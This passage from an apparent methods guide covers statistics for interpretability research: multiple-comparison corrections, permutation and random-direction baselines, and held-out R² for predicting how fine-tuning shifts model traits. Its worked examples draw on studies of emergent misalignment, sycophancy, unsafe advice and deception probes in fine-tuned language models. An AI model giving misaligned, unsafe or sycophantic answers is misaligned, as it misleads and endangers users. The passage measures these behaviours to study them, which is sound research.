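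The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the p-value at rank i with a limit of α × i/5. It finds the highest rank whose p-value is within the limit and counts every result up to that rank as a discovery. Deception passes at rank 4 (0.038 against 0.040), so the first four traits are all discoveries, including made-up facts, whose p-value is above the limit for its own rank. The procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the discoveries. This guarantee holds for independent tests and many kinds of positively related ones. The procedure suits a team screening traits for further study that can tolerate a few mistakes. A team that will publish one best layer should control the family-wise error rate, because that layer is its only finding.

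Most significant results can remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Schreiber and Goldstein tested for emergent misalignment in 23 runs of 12 open models. Seven runs gave p < 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one. Six of the seven had p < 0.001, below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0022, so they pass both the Bonferroni and Holm corrections. The seventh, a run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, had p between 0.01 and 0.05 and fails both.

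Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared ways of scoring a text with a probe and used Holm's method to correct for multiple comparisons. Reading the activation at the last token was significantly better than averaging over all tokens in 8 of 12 comparisons. Averaging seemed to work better for sentiment in two models, with 95% intervals that excluded zero, but neither difference was significant after the correction. They corrected for 18 comparisons because they had run six that were not in the table. Counting only the 12 published comparisons would have made the correction too lenient.

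### A permutation test on the maximum

The Bonferroni correction is valid for correlated tests but often too strict. If all 32 layers gave identical results, the team would in effect have run one test, but the correction would still divide α by 32. Bennett and colleagues make the same objection for brain scans, where neighboring voxels have similar values.

A permutation test on the maximum adapts to the similarity between layers. After each shuffle of the behavior scores among its eight datasets, the team recalculates r at all 32 layers and keeps only the strongest value, ignoring its sign. The p-value is

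p = (1 + number of shuffles with a maximum at least as strong as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Shuffling breaks any link between projection and behavior but leaves the projections unchanged, so similar layers stay similar. If a test of one layer gives a p-value of p, the test over 32 layers gives about p when the layers are identical and about 1 − (1 − p)³² when they are independent.

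The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be; with 500, it can't fall below 1/501, or about 0.002. Eight datasets have 40,320 possible orders, which is enough for 500 shuffles. The team has to move all the scores from one dataset together, because shuffling single checkpoints would treat related measurements as independent. It also has to repeat the entire search for every shuffle. If it tried two ways of computing the direction at each of 32 layers, it must take the maximum over all 64 results each time.

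### Choosing a layer on one set of data and testing it on another

A correction adjusts the p-value but doesn't change the inflated r. To estimate the correlation's real strength, researchers have to choose the layer on one set of data and measure its performance on another. Two 2026 studies measured how much difference this makes and got very different results.

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) studied six models pretrained on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. They fitted a probe at each internal stage of each model, then chose the best stage once using the test data and once using separate validation data. They did this on three benchmarks, with both pretrained and random weights, which gave 36 comparisons. Most of the scores are AUROCs. The AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative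 one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Choosing the stage by test score instead of on validation data raised the reported test score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of the 36 comparisons, it also reversed the conclusion, because the test-chosen stage scored higher than the model's output stage and the validation-chosen stage scored lower. For the model LuMamba on an Alzheimer's dataset, an apparent gain of 0.006 became a loss of 0.139 when the stage was chosen on validation data. In 11 comparisons, an intermediate stage chosen on validation data still beat the output stage, by as much as 0.202.

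Only part of the 0.034 is inflation from chance variation in the test data. Some of it arises because selecting on a small validation set sometimes yields a mediocre stage. The difference can never be negative, because no other test score can exceed the highest one.

Sadeghi and Becker found almost no difference between a layer fixed in advance and the best layer they tested. They built a series of probe directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models and measured them at ten depths. Their fixed layer was about 44% of the way through each model. When they chose the best direction at each layer on the same data they used to score it, the fixed layer's AUROC was within 0.005 of the best layer's. When they chose the direction on one half of the held-out data and scored it on the other half, the largest gap was 0.006. Splitting the data this way changed which layer was best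 in only one of the six combinations of model and concept.

Differences in noise explain much of this contrast. If ten layers are equally good and their errors are independent, the best will look better than it is by about 1.5 standard errors on average. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker had 2,938 answers to 409 questions, and the standard error of an AUROC was about 0.004, so the expected inflation is about 0.006. The Alzheimer's dataset has 159 test recordings. With balanced classes, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.04, so the expected inflation would be about 0.06. Both inflation figures are rough upper estimates, because the layers are tested on the same examples and their errors are therefore correlated. But the 159 recordings come from only four people, which makes the true standard error for the Alzheimer's dataset larger.

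It also matters how much the layers really differ. In the language models, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 from three-eighths of the depth upward, so a poor choice of layer in that range lowered AUROC only slightly. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found even less variation for deception in Llama 3.1 8B, where every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996 on training data. They chose the layer by cross-validation on the training data, so the choice could not bias the results on their other test sets. Their best layers were 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations, so a study that looks for one shared layer may miss a trait that another layer shows more clearly.

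Choosing directions on one half of the data and testing them on the other mattered more for Sadeghi and Becker's weaker effects. Near the top of Gemma 3 12B, steering hardly changed truthfulness, and the direction that worked best on the first half pushed the model slightly the wrong way on the second. The effect on sentiment was much stronger, and directions chosen on one half steered 27% to 56% more strongly on the other half than the usual difference-in-means direction. This is good evidence that the gain didn't come from luck in choosing the direction, but it disappeared in two of the three models when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for probing and steering.

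Repeating the training run with a different seed can also provide the separate test. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest checkpoint at which a model had learned to write insecure code but showed no significant loss of alignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 with both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who chose step 24 from the first run would have stopped too late in the second.

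The hypothetical team has only eight datasets, too few to split in half. It could instead leave out one dataset at a time, use the other seven to choose the layer and fit a line, and then predict the behavior score for the one it left out. The eight prediction errors would then include the error that comes from choosing a layer.

### Searches that nobody counts

All of these corrections need a list of what the team tried. A team can easily count 32 layers, but it may also have reworded the prompts, dropped a dataset that looked odd, or moved the cut-off for harmful answers after seeing a first plot. For example, a team that could classify a score of exactly 30 as either harmful or harmless has two chances at a good correlation.

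Researchers can run into this problem even if they calculate only one p-value. Suppose a team plots its data, sees that the relationship looks clearest without incoherent answers, excludes them, and runs one test. If the data had been different, it would have run a different test. The reported p-value can be invalid because the choice of test depended on the data, an argument known as the garden of forking paths and summarized in *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026). This can happen without any dishonesty. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" statistics for months, until they no longer know which came first.

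Different analysts can reach very different results from the same data. In a study that Balaji and colleagues cite, 29 teams analyzed whether soccer referees give more red cards to players of color. Their odds ratios ran from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for players of color) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). Balaji and colleagues also review work by Bertran and colleagues, who found that language models working as independent analysts disagreed about as much as human teams, and that changing the model or its assigned persona shifted the results. AI agents are also much cheaper to run than teams of human analysts, which makes it easier to try many analyses. A researcher who asks an agent for ten analyses and keeps the clearest has searched over all ten, including any choices the agent made without mentioning them.

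### Eight questions about misalignment

The choice of test questions affected one of the best-known numbers in this field. Schreiber and Goldstein say that Betley and colleagues, who first reported emergent misalignment, selected the eight open-ended questions in the standard test afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior". GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on those eight questions, compared with 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

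These eight questions may really be more provocative than the others, in which case asking them again would give about 20% again, whereas a layer that scored best by chance will do worse on new data. For open-ended questions in general, 6% is a better estimate of the rate than 20%.

The effect exists regardless of the selection, since models fine-tuned on secure code showed no such misalignment. The eight questions can still be useful for comparing models, since they give fine-tuned models much the same ranking as Domingues and colleagues' larger benchmark. Schreiber and Goldstein's 240 sentences avoid this particular selection.

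### A multiverse of circuits

In a multiverse analysis, researchers list every defensible option at each step, run all the combinations, and report the full range of results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applies this method to circuits, which are sets of connections inside a model that researchers hold responsible for a behavior. It tests GPT-2 small on working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

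Mahale varied seven choices, including the metric for judging a circuit, the method for disabling connections outside it and the rule for setting its size. Every option came from published code, and Mahale set the plan before the main run. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its location in the model and its size.

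If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of combinations that lead to each statement, two combinations picked at random disagree with a probability of about

1 − (s₁² + s₂² + …)

This came to 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of combinations, was that a large circuit lay mainly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that a small circuit lay in the late layers.

Fixing the metric reduced disagreement to 59.4%, a larger reduction than from fixing any other single choice. Fixing the seed, which determined the sample of prompts, reduced it only to 73.1%. An analyst who repeated one analysis with several seeds would therefore see stable results and not learn how much they depended on the metric.

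The 73.2% probably overstates how much analysts would disagree about the mechanism, because part of the disagreement is about circuit size, which depends largely on the threshold each analyst chooses. Among circuits of equal size, statements about location alone differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits, so the circuits carry some information. The threshold rule also rejected almost no combinations that used one of the four metrics but 78% of those that used another. As a result, one metric supplied more than half of the surviving circuits. Mahale tested only one small model on one task, so the figures may not apply to larger models.

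The invented team could run the same kind of analysis. Suppose it had two ways of computing a direction, three choices of token position, two cut-offs for harmful answers and two rules for incoherent ones. With 32 layers, that makes 768 versions of r. A plot of all 768 would show whether 0.90 is typical or extreme. The versions all use the same eight datasets, so they are not separate evidence. To correct for the whole search, the team could rerun all 768 on shuffled scores and use the permutation test on the maximum.

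## What should a predictor have to beat?

Shuffling the behavior scores shows what the invented team would find if its projections had nothing to do with behavior. If the real correlation beats the shuffled ones, the projections carry some information about behavior. But that information may not come from the trait direction, or from anything the model learned in training.

In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe on a language model's activations picked the right emotion out of ten for 63.6% of written descriptions. Chance is 10%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels got 10.6%. But a classifier that saw only word counts got 54.6%. The probe therefore beat chance by about 54 points but beat the word-count classifier by only 9.

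Each control in this table tests a different explanation for a good score.

| Control | How to build it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the scores at random and repeat the whole analysis | Chance or overfitting produced the result |
| Text features | Fit the same kind of classifier to word counts | The wording is enough |
| Randomized network | Repeat the analysis on the same architecture with random weights | The network's training is irrelevant |
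| Random direction | Draw every coordinate at random | Any direction would do |
| Direction in the main subspace | Mix the directions in which activations vary most, with random weights | Any direction with a lot of variation would do |
| Sign-randomized direction | Swap "trait" and "opposite" at random within each pair of examples, then average | The method gives such a direction whatever the labels |
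| Neutral fine-tuning | Train on data without the trait | Any fine-tuning would cause the change |

### Words alone

The usual text baseline counts how often each word occurs, gives less weight to words that appear in most texts, and fits a logistic regression to the weighted counts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes for unsafe prompts with four text classifiers on the same cross-validation folds. One classifier uses single words, another uses words and adjacent pairs, the third uses short sequences of characters, and the fourth uses the prompt's length. The best of the four is the baseline. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds surface statistics, such as punctuation, and a probe on the input embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

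How much activations add to word patterns depends on the behavior. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns alone gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaking, which a few distinctive words are often enough to identify. For sentiment they gave 0.83, compared with 0.97 from activations, because word counts miss phrases such as "not bad". *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes for sycophancy beat word counts by 0.03 to 0.08 in a Llama model and by 0.01 to 0.03 in a Gemma model. These gaps are small enough that the probes may partly be detecting wording.

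*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for a probe over word-based classifiers. The researchers trained the probe and several word-based classifiers on synthetic conversations, then tested them on other datasets, where the probe did significantly better than the best word-based classifier. Words that separate the classes in one dataset often fail to do so in another, so testing on different datasets can reveal an advantage that would not show up on data similar to the training set.

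The baseline also needs as much training data as it would get in practice. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word classifier for toxicity scored 0.84 with 500 labeled examples and 0.90 with about 5,000.

The hypothetical team ran the same neutral prompts at every checkpoint, so prompt wording can't explain the correlation it found. The simplest competing predictors are the number of training steps and the content of the training data.

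### Untrained networks

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for sentiment in a BERT model with entirely random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated the main components of every layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

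They point out that this is the easy case, because a standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than the effect found in a randomized network. They therefore propose calculating a p-value as in a permutation test, but using randomized networks instead of shuffled data.

In a test with 100 randomized networks and 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the randomized networks. A randomized network can still predict sentiment because it gives each word its own vector. The average over a sentence preserves some information about its words, and a probe can learn which words go with good reviews. A randomized network is therefore partly another kind of word-count baseline.

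Trained networks passed the test on other tasks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT beat the randomized networks. To test predictions of where places are, Méloux and colleagues randomized the layers of a small Pythia model but kept its trained input embeddings. This is a stricter test because it isolates what the later layers add. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the randomized ones.

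Méloux and colleagues also distinguish estimation error from non-identifiability. Estimation error is variation due to the particular sample, seed or settings, and more data and proper corrections reduce it. An explanation is non-identifiable if incompatible alternatives fit the evidence equally well. In their example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. "The first unit determines the output" and "the second unit determines the output" both predict every output perfectly, so testing more inputs can't separate them. Setting just one unit to 1 while the input is 0 separates them, because the two explanations then predict different outputs. Similarly, if two projections rise together in every training run, more runs of the same kind can't show which one matters.

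### Random directions

A random direction can correlate strongly with behavior because r ignores the size of a projection. Suppose fine-tuning moves the average activation along a straight line, so that at checkpoint i it is a₀ + tᵢw. Its projection onto any direction d of length 1 is

a₀ · d + tᵢ(w · d)

The projection changes between checkpoints only through tᵢ, which is multiplied by a constant. Unless d is exactly perpendicular to w, the projection therefore has the same correlation with behavior as tᵢ, apart from the sign. A trait direction with r = 0.90 would predict behavior no better than a random direction.

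Real activations don't move along a perfect line, so the team has to check how well random directions do. It could draw 1,000 of them, compute r for each across the same checkpoints, and count how many have an absolute value of r of at least 0.90. If many do, the team's result mainly shows that activations and behavior change together. The trait direction could still stand out if activations move much further along it than along random ones, or if the sycophancy direction predicts sycophancy better than the unsafe-advice direction does.

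Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used random directions as predictors. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice or insecure code and had an LLM judge score the answers to each test question for harmlessness. To predict these scores from the models before fine-tuning, they projected each question's activation onto 150 random directions, squared the projections, and fitted a linear model that drops weak predictors. Cross-validated R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.52. On the 1,414 general questions, the typical error fell from about 26.5 points out of 100 to about 20.

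None of the 150 directions specifically represented harm, but together they probably preserved much of the information about each question's topic. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in image classification. As the number of random projections grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier using all the activations, and projections meant to represent real concepts did only marginally better than random ones. One trait projection with an R² of 0.3 is therefore not worse than 150 random ones that together reach 0.5, and a fair comparison uses as many random directions as trait directions.

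Random directions predicted poorly in another analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which examined whether test questions that resembled the training questions also shifted in similar ways during fine-tuning. When they measured resemblance along the 128 main directions of the training questions, the average R² in one layer was 0.84, compared with 0.03 for 128 random directions. The gap was smaller when they averaged activations over all tokens (0.25 compared with 0.09).

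Human judgment also needs this control. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which annotators looked for a common theme in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction in BERT. They found a theme for 80% of the model's coordinates and 82% of random directions, but only 14% of random sets of sentences.

### Three families of null directions

A random direction can also be too easy to beat. In a space of d dimensions, its squared cosine with any fixed direction averages 1/d, so it is almost perpendicular to the trait direction when d is large. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66% on average. The median reduction was about 2,550 times that from removing a random direction, but the paper notes that the random baseline mainly reflects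 the number of dimensions. It also used only ten random directions per case, too few for any single case to reach p < 0.05.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested harder alternatives. They averaged the differences within 128 pairs of activations to build a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, then compared its steering effect with those of 960 null directions from three families. Isotropic directions were completely random. Subspace directions were random mixtures of the eight main components of the activations. Sign-randomized directions came from the same 128 differences, but a coin flip set the sign of each one. Luo and colleagues scaled every direction so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount.

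| Null family | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | Share with cosine above 0.5 | Directions with a larger effect | p after Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Main subspace | 0.338 | 7.8% | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Sign-randomized | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The real direction beat the isotropic and subspace directions at the preregistered limit of 0.01, but not the sign-randomized ones. The four directions that outperformed it were all close to it, each with a cosine of at least 0.80.

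Flipping signs at random might seem to cancel whatever the pairs have in common. It does so only on average. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, u the real direction scaled to length 1, and pᵢ = dᵢ · u the part of the difference along it. With n pairs and random signs, the part of the new average along u has a standard deviation of rms(pᵢ)/√n, where rms is the square root of the average square. The length of the new average is about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. Both shrink as n grows, but their ratio does not:

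A = rms(pᵢ) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Rescaling a sign-randomized direction restores its length, but its cosine with the real direction still has a standard deviation of about A. Here A was 0.61, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577, and adding more pairs would not reduce it. If all the differences were identical, every sign-randomized direction would be either the real one or its exact opposite. About half would match the real effect, so p would be about 0.5 even though the pairs were perfectly consistent.

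Luo and colleagues stress that the test is still valid despite this alignment. The p-value is correct if the signs are interchangeable when the labels carry no information. But a failure may mean that the null directions resemble the real one, so they recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines.

Passing the isotropic test is also only modest evidence that a direction is special. Isotropic directions produced 26.5% of the real direction's effect on average, and directions with a cosine near 0.3 to it produced 73%. The real direction affects the behavior, and reversing it reversed the effect, but many other directions would work nearly as well. These effect sizes come from one behavior in one layer of one model.

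### When beating noise is not enough

Fine-tuning changes a model's weight matrices, and some researchers describe each change by its rank, roughly the number of independent directions it uses. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) found that instruction training on a small Qwen model used 97% of the available directions by a common count. Random noise scored 99.6%, so the high score is little evidence that the change was diffuse. Stable rank, another measure, gives more weight to the strongest directions. The same update scored 0.097 on it and noise scored 0.436, so the update was far more concentrated than noise.

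Altaf calls beating noise "necessary but not sufficient", because almost anything a network learns beats noise. Training on Wikipedia gave a stable rank of 0.093, and training on Python code gave 0.094. The difference between instruction training and Wikipedia training was 0.004 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.010). Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers gave 0.053. Swapping the labels in a random half of those pairs, which left no overall preference to learn, gave 0.055. The concentrated shape indicated by a low stable rank therefore comes from training in general and is not a sign of alignment.

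A random change of the same size can also show that a measurement is uninformative. Other researchers had noticed that post-training barely alters the effective rank of a model's full weight matrices, and concluded that post-training is superficial. In Qwen3-0.6B, the real update changed effective rank by 0.13%. A random update of equal size changed it by only 0.5%, yet cut accuracy on school mathematics from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. A small change in effective rank therefore doesn't show that an update is superficial.

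A steering direction can also have a larger effect than random directions without changing the judgment it was meant to change. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered four models that judged behavior as taboo, normal or expected by choosing A, B or C. After they subtracted the average effect of random directions of equal length, a large effect of 4.63 remained. They then changed which letter stood for which judgment and kept the steering direction the same. In one arrangement, the effect was 3.00 on the original letters and −0.33 on the intended judgments, so the direction was mostly steering toward a letter. On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter.

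### Forecasts without activations

Predictors of what fine-tuning will do have other baselines to beat. One is the change that neutral training data can cause in a trait. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on data with no preference for any animal still became more or less likely to name particular ones. The rates fluctuated most for the animals that the models named most often at the start, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. The paper recommends comparing each change with the change in a neutral run. Hunter and colleagues include such an average shift among their predictors, along with forecasts from Claude Opus 5.5. Those forecasts correlate at about 0.35 with the real spillover.

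A baseline can also improve during training. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to predict their own behavior. Their predictions improved, but so did a baseline that predicted each model's behavior from the average behavior of other models, because fine-tuning had made the models more typical. Only improvement beyond the baseline's counts as self-knowledge.

Reading the training data is a stronger baseline. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given kind of misbehavior. An increase counts only if it is significant and larger than the model's drift under harmless fine-tuning. About 22% of test cases met this standard, so always answering "no" would be right about 78% of the time.

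Frontier models that forecast from samples of the data had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.65. A more structured forecaster reached 0.80 on stronger models and datasets it had not seen. It combined a language model's ratings of the data with how often each kind of misbehavior usually emerges and how often the model already showed it. The published range of 0.774 to 0.827 covers one standard error on each side, so a 95% interval would be about 0.75 to 0.85.

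This forecaster uses no activations, so an internal measurement for the same task should have to beat 0.80 instead of 0.50. However, the outcomes come from multiple-choice questions and may not match what the models do in conversation. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) offers datasets with unexpected effects as a harder test of methods of this kind.

### Reporting the gain

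A study should report how far its predictor beats the strongest simple baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) subtracts the strongest baseline's score from the probe's peak score and reports the difference in percentage points. Unless researchers choose the peak layer on separate data, part of that difference may come from picking the best of several layers.

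The gain needs its own interval. Both predictors face the same test cases, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. If their standard errors are s₁ and s₂ and the correlation between their errors is c, the standard error of the difference is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2c·s₁s₂)

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.91 and a word classifier has 0.88, each with a standard error of 0.02. If the correlation between the two estimates is 0.8, the gain of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.013 and a 95% interval from about 0.005 to 0.055. Treating the estimates as independent would widen the interval to −0.025 to 0.085, and the gain could no longer be distinguished from zero. A paired bootstrap accounts for the correlation automatically by resampling the independent units, scoring both predictors on each resample, and recording the difference.

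For a correlation, the team can ask what the projection adds once the rival is known. Suppose a language model rates how risky each of the eight datasets looks, and its ratings correlate at 0.80 with behavior and at 0.80 with the projection. The projection's own correlation with behavior is 0.90. Its partial correlation, which removes what the ratings already explain from both variables, is

(0.90 − 0.80 × 0.80) / √[(1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.80²)] = 0.72

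Adding the projection to the ratings would raise R² from 0.64 to 0.83, a substantial gain if it is real. But controlling for one variable reduces the effective sample size in Fisher's formula by one, so the standard error is 1/√(8 − 4), or 0.5. The 95% interval for the partial correlation runs from −0.07 to 0.96, so eight datasets are too few to show that the projection adds anything to reading the data.

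## Do these relationships hold for new traits, datasets and models?

The hypothetical team can measure how well its projection fits the eight datasets it used, but a developer needs to know how far off its predictions would be for a ninth. Researchers estimate this by testing the predictor on held-out cases, which they did not use to fit it.

### Held-out R²

Let y be the observed score of a held-out case, ŷ its predicted score and ȳ the average of the held-out scores. Then

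held-out R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A perfect predictor scores 1, and guessing the held-out average every time scores 0. A negative score means the predictions had larger squared errors than that guess, and the score has no lower limit.

When researchers fit a line with one predictor and score it on the same points, R² equals r squared and can't be negative. On new cases the two can differ greatly, because r does not use the differences between predicted and observed values (Li, 2017, *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data*). Suppose a line fitted to older models predicts scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 for a new model on four datasets, and the real scores are 40, 45, 50 and 55. The correlation is 1, but the squared errors add up to 2,150 and the squared deviations of the real scores from their average add up to 125, so held-out R² is 1 − 2,150/125, or −16.2. A developer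 who used these predictions to reject any dataset that scores above 35 would approve three of the four, even though all of them exceed the limit. *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness*, which predicts personality from brain scans, warns against squaring r to get R² in cross-validation.

R² also depends on how much the held-out scores vary. If the typical error is 10 points, R² is 0.75 when the scores' standard deviation is 20, zero when it is 10, and −3 when it is 5. *Multivariate lesion symptom mapping for predicting trajectories of recovery from aphasia* therefore reports the typical error as well.

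In small studies, zero is a slightly too strict benchmark for held-out R². If researchers leave out one case at a time and predict it with the average of the others, R² is below zero, as Žliobaitė and Tatti (2016) note in *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation*. Leaving out a high score lowers the average of the rest, and leaving out a low one raises it, so each guess is further from the real score than the full average would be. With n cases, this baseline scores 1 − [n/(n − 1)]², which is −0.31 for eight datasets, and its guesses correlate with the real scores at exactly −1. A fair comparison divides the predictor's squared error by this baseline's. Held-out R² is also an estimate with a standard error, which *The out-of-sample R²* (2023) shows how to calculate.

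### What to leave out

| Left out of the fitting | A good score supports use on | Still shared with the fitting data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | New questions | Traits, datasets and models |
| Datasets | New fine-tuning data | Traits and models |
| Traits | New behaviors | Models, and usually the judge |
| Models | New models | Traits and datasets, and perhaps an ancestor |
| Model families | Models from other developers | Traits and datasets |

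*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a classifier can predict whether steering will work, both on new prompts for familiar concepts and on unfamiliar concepts. The researchers steered three small models toward 150 concepts, from using emojis to speaking as a caring peer, and collected 1.4 million answers. An LLM judge labeled each answer as steered too little, successfully or too much, and the classifier predicted the label from the model's activations during the first few tokens. They scored it with macro-F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. For steering directions built from average differences in activations, it scored about 0.80 on new prompts and 0.72 on unfamiliar concepts, while random guessing would score about a third. Some of the 0.72 probably comes from steering strength alone, since weak steering tends to do nothing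 and strong steering tends to ruin the text.

Leaving a trait out of a trait-by-trait table means removing both its row and its column. Otherwise, the data used to fit the predictor still include information about how easily that trait shifts.

### Nested cross-validation

Holding out a dataset is of little use if it has already influenced the choice of layer. Nested cross-validation prevents this by choosing the layer again in each round of testing, without using the held-out data.

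Suppose the invented team leaves out dataset 1. At each of the 32 layers, it leaves out each of the other seven datasets in turn, fits a line to the remaining six, and predicts the seventh. It picks the layer with the smallest total error, refits that layer's line on all seven datasets, and predicts dataset 1. It then repeats the whole procedure, leaving out each of the other datasets in turn. The inner loops fit 8 × 32 × 7 = 1,792 lines, but this takes very little computing because the team needs to collect the activations only once.

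Different rounds may pick different layers, so the final R² measures the performance of the whole procedure, not of any single layer. To get a usable predictor, the team runs the inner loop once more on all eight datasets. The inner loop also has to leave out whole datasets, not single checkpoints.

The same rule applies to everything else the team chooses or builds using its data, including the trait directions. The invented team extracted its directions before fine-tuning, so they contain no information about the eight datasets. If the team had extracted them from fine-tuned checkpoints, it would have to rebuild them in each round without using the held-out dataset.

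### One line for five models

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* is one of the few studies of trained-in behavior that report held-out R² for new models. It examines how often a model shows a trait on subjects other than the one it was trained on. The researchers fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, plus Llama-3, OLMo-3 and Falcon Mamba. For unsafe advice, they trained the models on medical questions or extreme sports and also tested them on subjects such as cooking and home repairs. For sycophancy, they trained on legal or medical questions and also tested on subjects such as finance. An LLM judge classified each answer.

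A straight line through the raw rates could predict values below 0% or above 100%. The researchers therefore applied the probit transformation, which converts a rate into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. They then fitted

probit(rate in new subject) = α + β × probit(rate in training subject)

For example, if α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of questions in its training subject would give them to 31% in the new subject. A model with a rate of 84% in the training subject would have a rate of 54% in the new one.

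For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main analysis, a single line fitted to the runs of all five models had an R² of at least 0.9. These fits are strong, but the R² values come from the same runs used to fit the lines. The researchers also varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². The runs therefore range from almost no change to unsafe rates as high as 98%, and such a wide range raises R².

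The appendix reports a harder test on 18 pairs, including four more for sycophancy. The researchers fitted each line with one model left out and used it to predict that model's rates, then repeated the test with whole model families left out.

| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median R², one model left out | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with negative R² | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Median typical error | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |
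| Median R², one family left out | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Tests with negative R² | 6 of 40 | 0 of 32 |
| Median typical error | 11.2 points | 10.6 points |

The typical errors for the two traits are almost equal, at about 10 percentage points. Much of the gap between the R² values of 0.67 and 0.94 therefore probably comes from differences in how widely the rates vary, although the comparison is rough because the study calculates R² on the probit scale. In runs that updated only the first or last three layers, sycophancy was about as common in new subjects as in the training subject. Unsafe advice usually spread less, so its rates in new subjects varied less and the same error lowered R² more. For sycophancy, using the training subject's rate as the forecast might work nearly as well as the fitted line.

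OLMo-3 departed from the shared line. After training on extreme sports, its slope for unsafe medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. With these slopes, if unsafe medical advice started at 10% and training raised unsafe sports advice from 16% to 84%, unsafe medical advice would rise to about 17% in OLMo-3 and to between 31% and 52% in the others. OLMo-3 also had the worst score in the study. When the researchers left it out and predicted its unsafe cooking advice after sports training, R² was −6.81 and the typical error was 14.3 points. That error is about 1.4 times the median. R² is so low mainly because OLMo-3's rate of unsafe cooking advice hardly varied.

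Leaving out whole families barely lowered the scores, but this is limited evidence about new families because three of the four families contain a single model. For those three, leaving out the family is the same test as leaving out the model, so only the 18 tests that remove both Qwen2.5 models are new. The single-model tests on Llama-3, OLMo-3 and Falcon Mamba are better evidence about new families, because each is the only model from its family.

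The relationship also stayed close to a straight line on the probit scale when the researchers changed the judge, with an R² of about 0.9 or higher. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, they rescored 547,156 medical and home-repair answers with GPT-4o and the rubric common in work on emergent misalignment. This stricter rubric lowered the share classed as unsafe from 25.4% to 4.3%.

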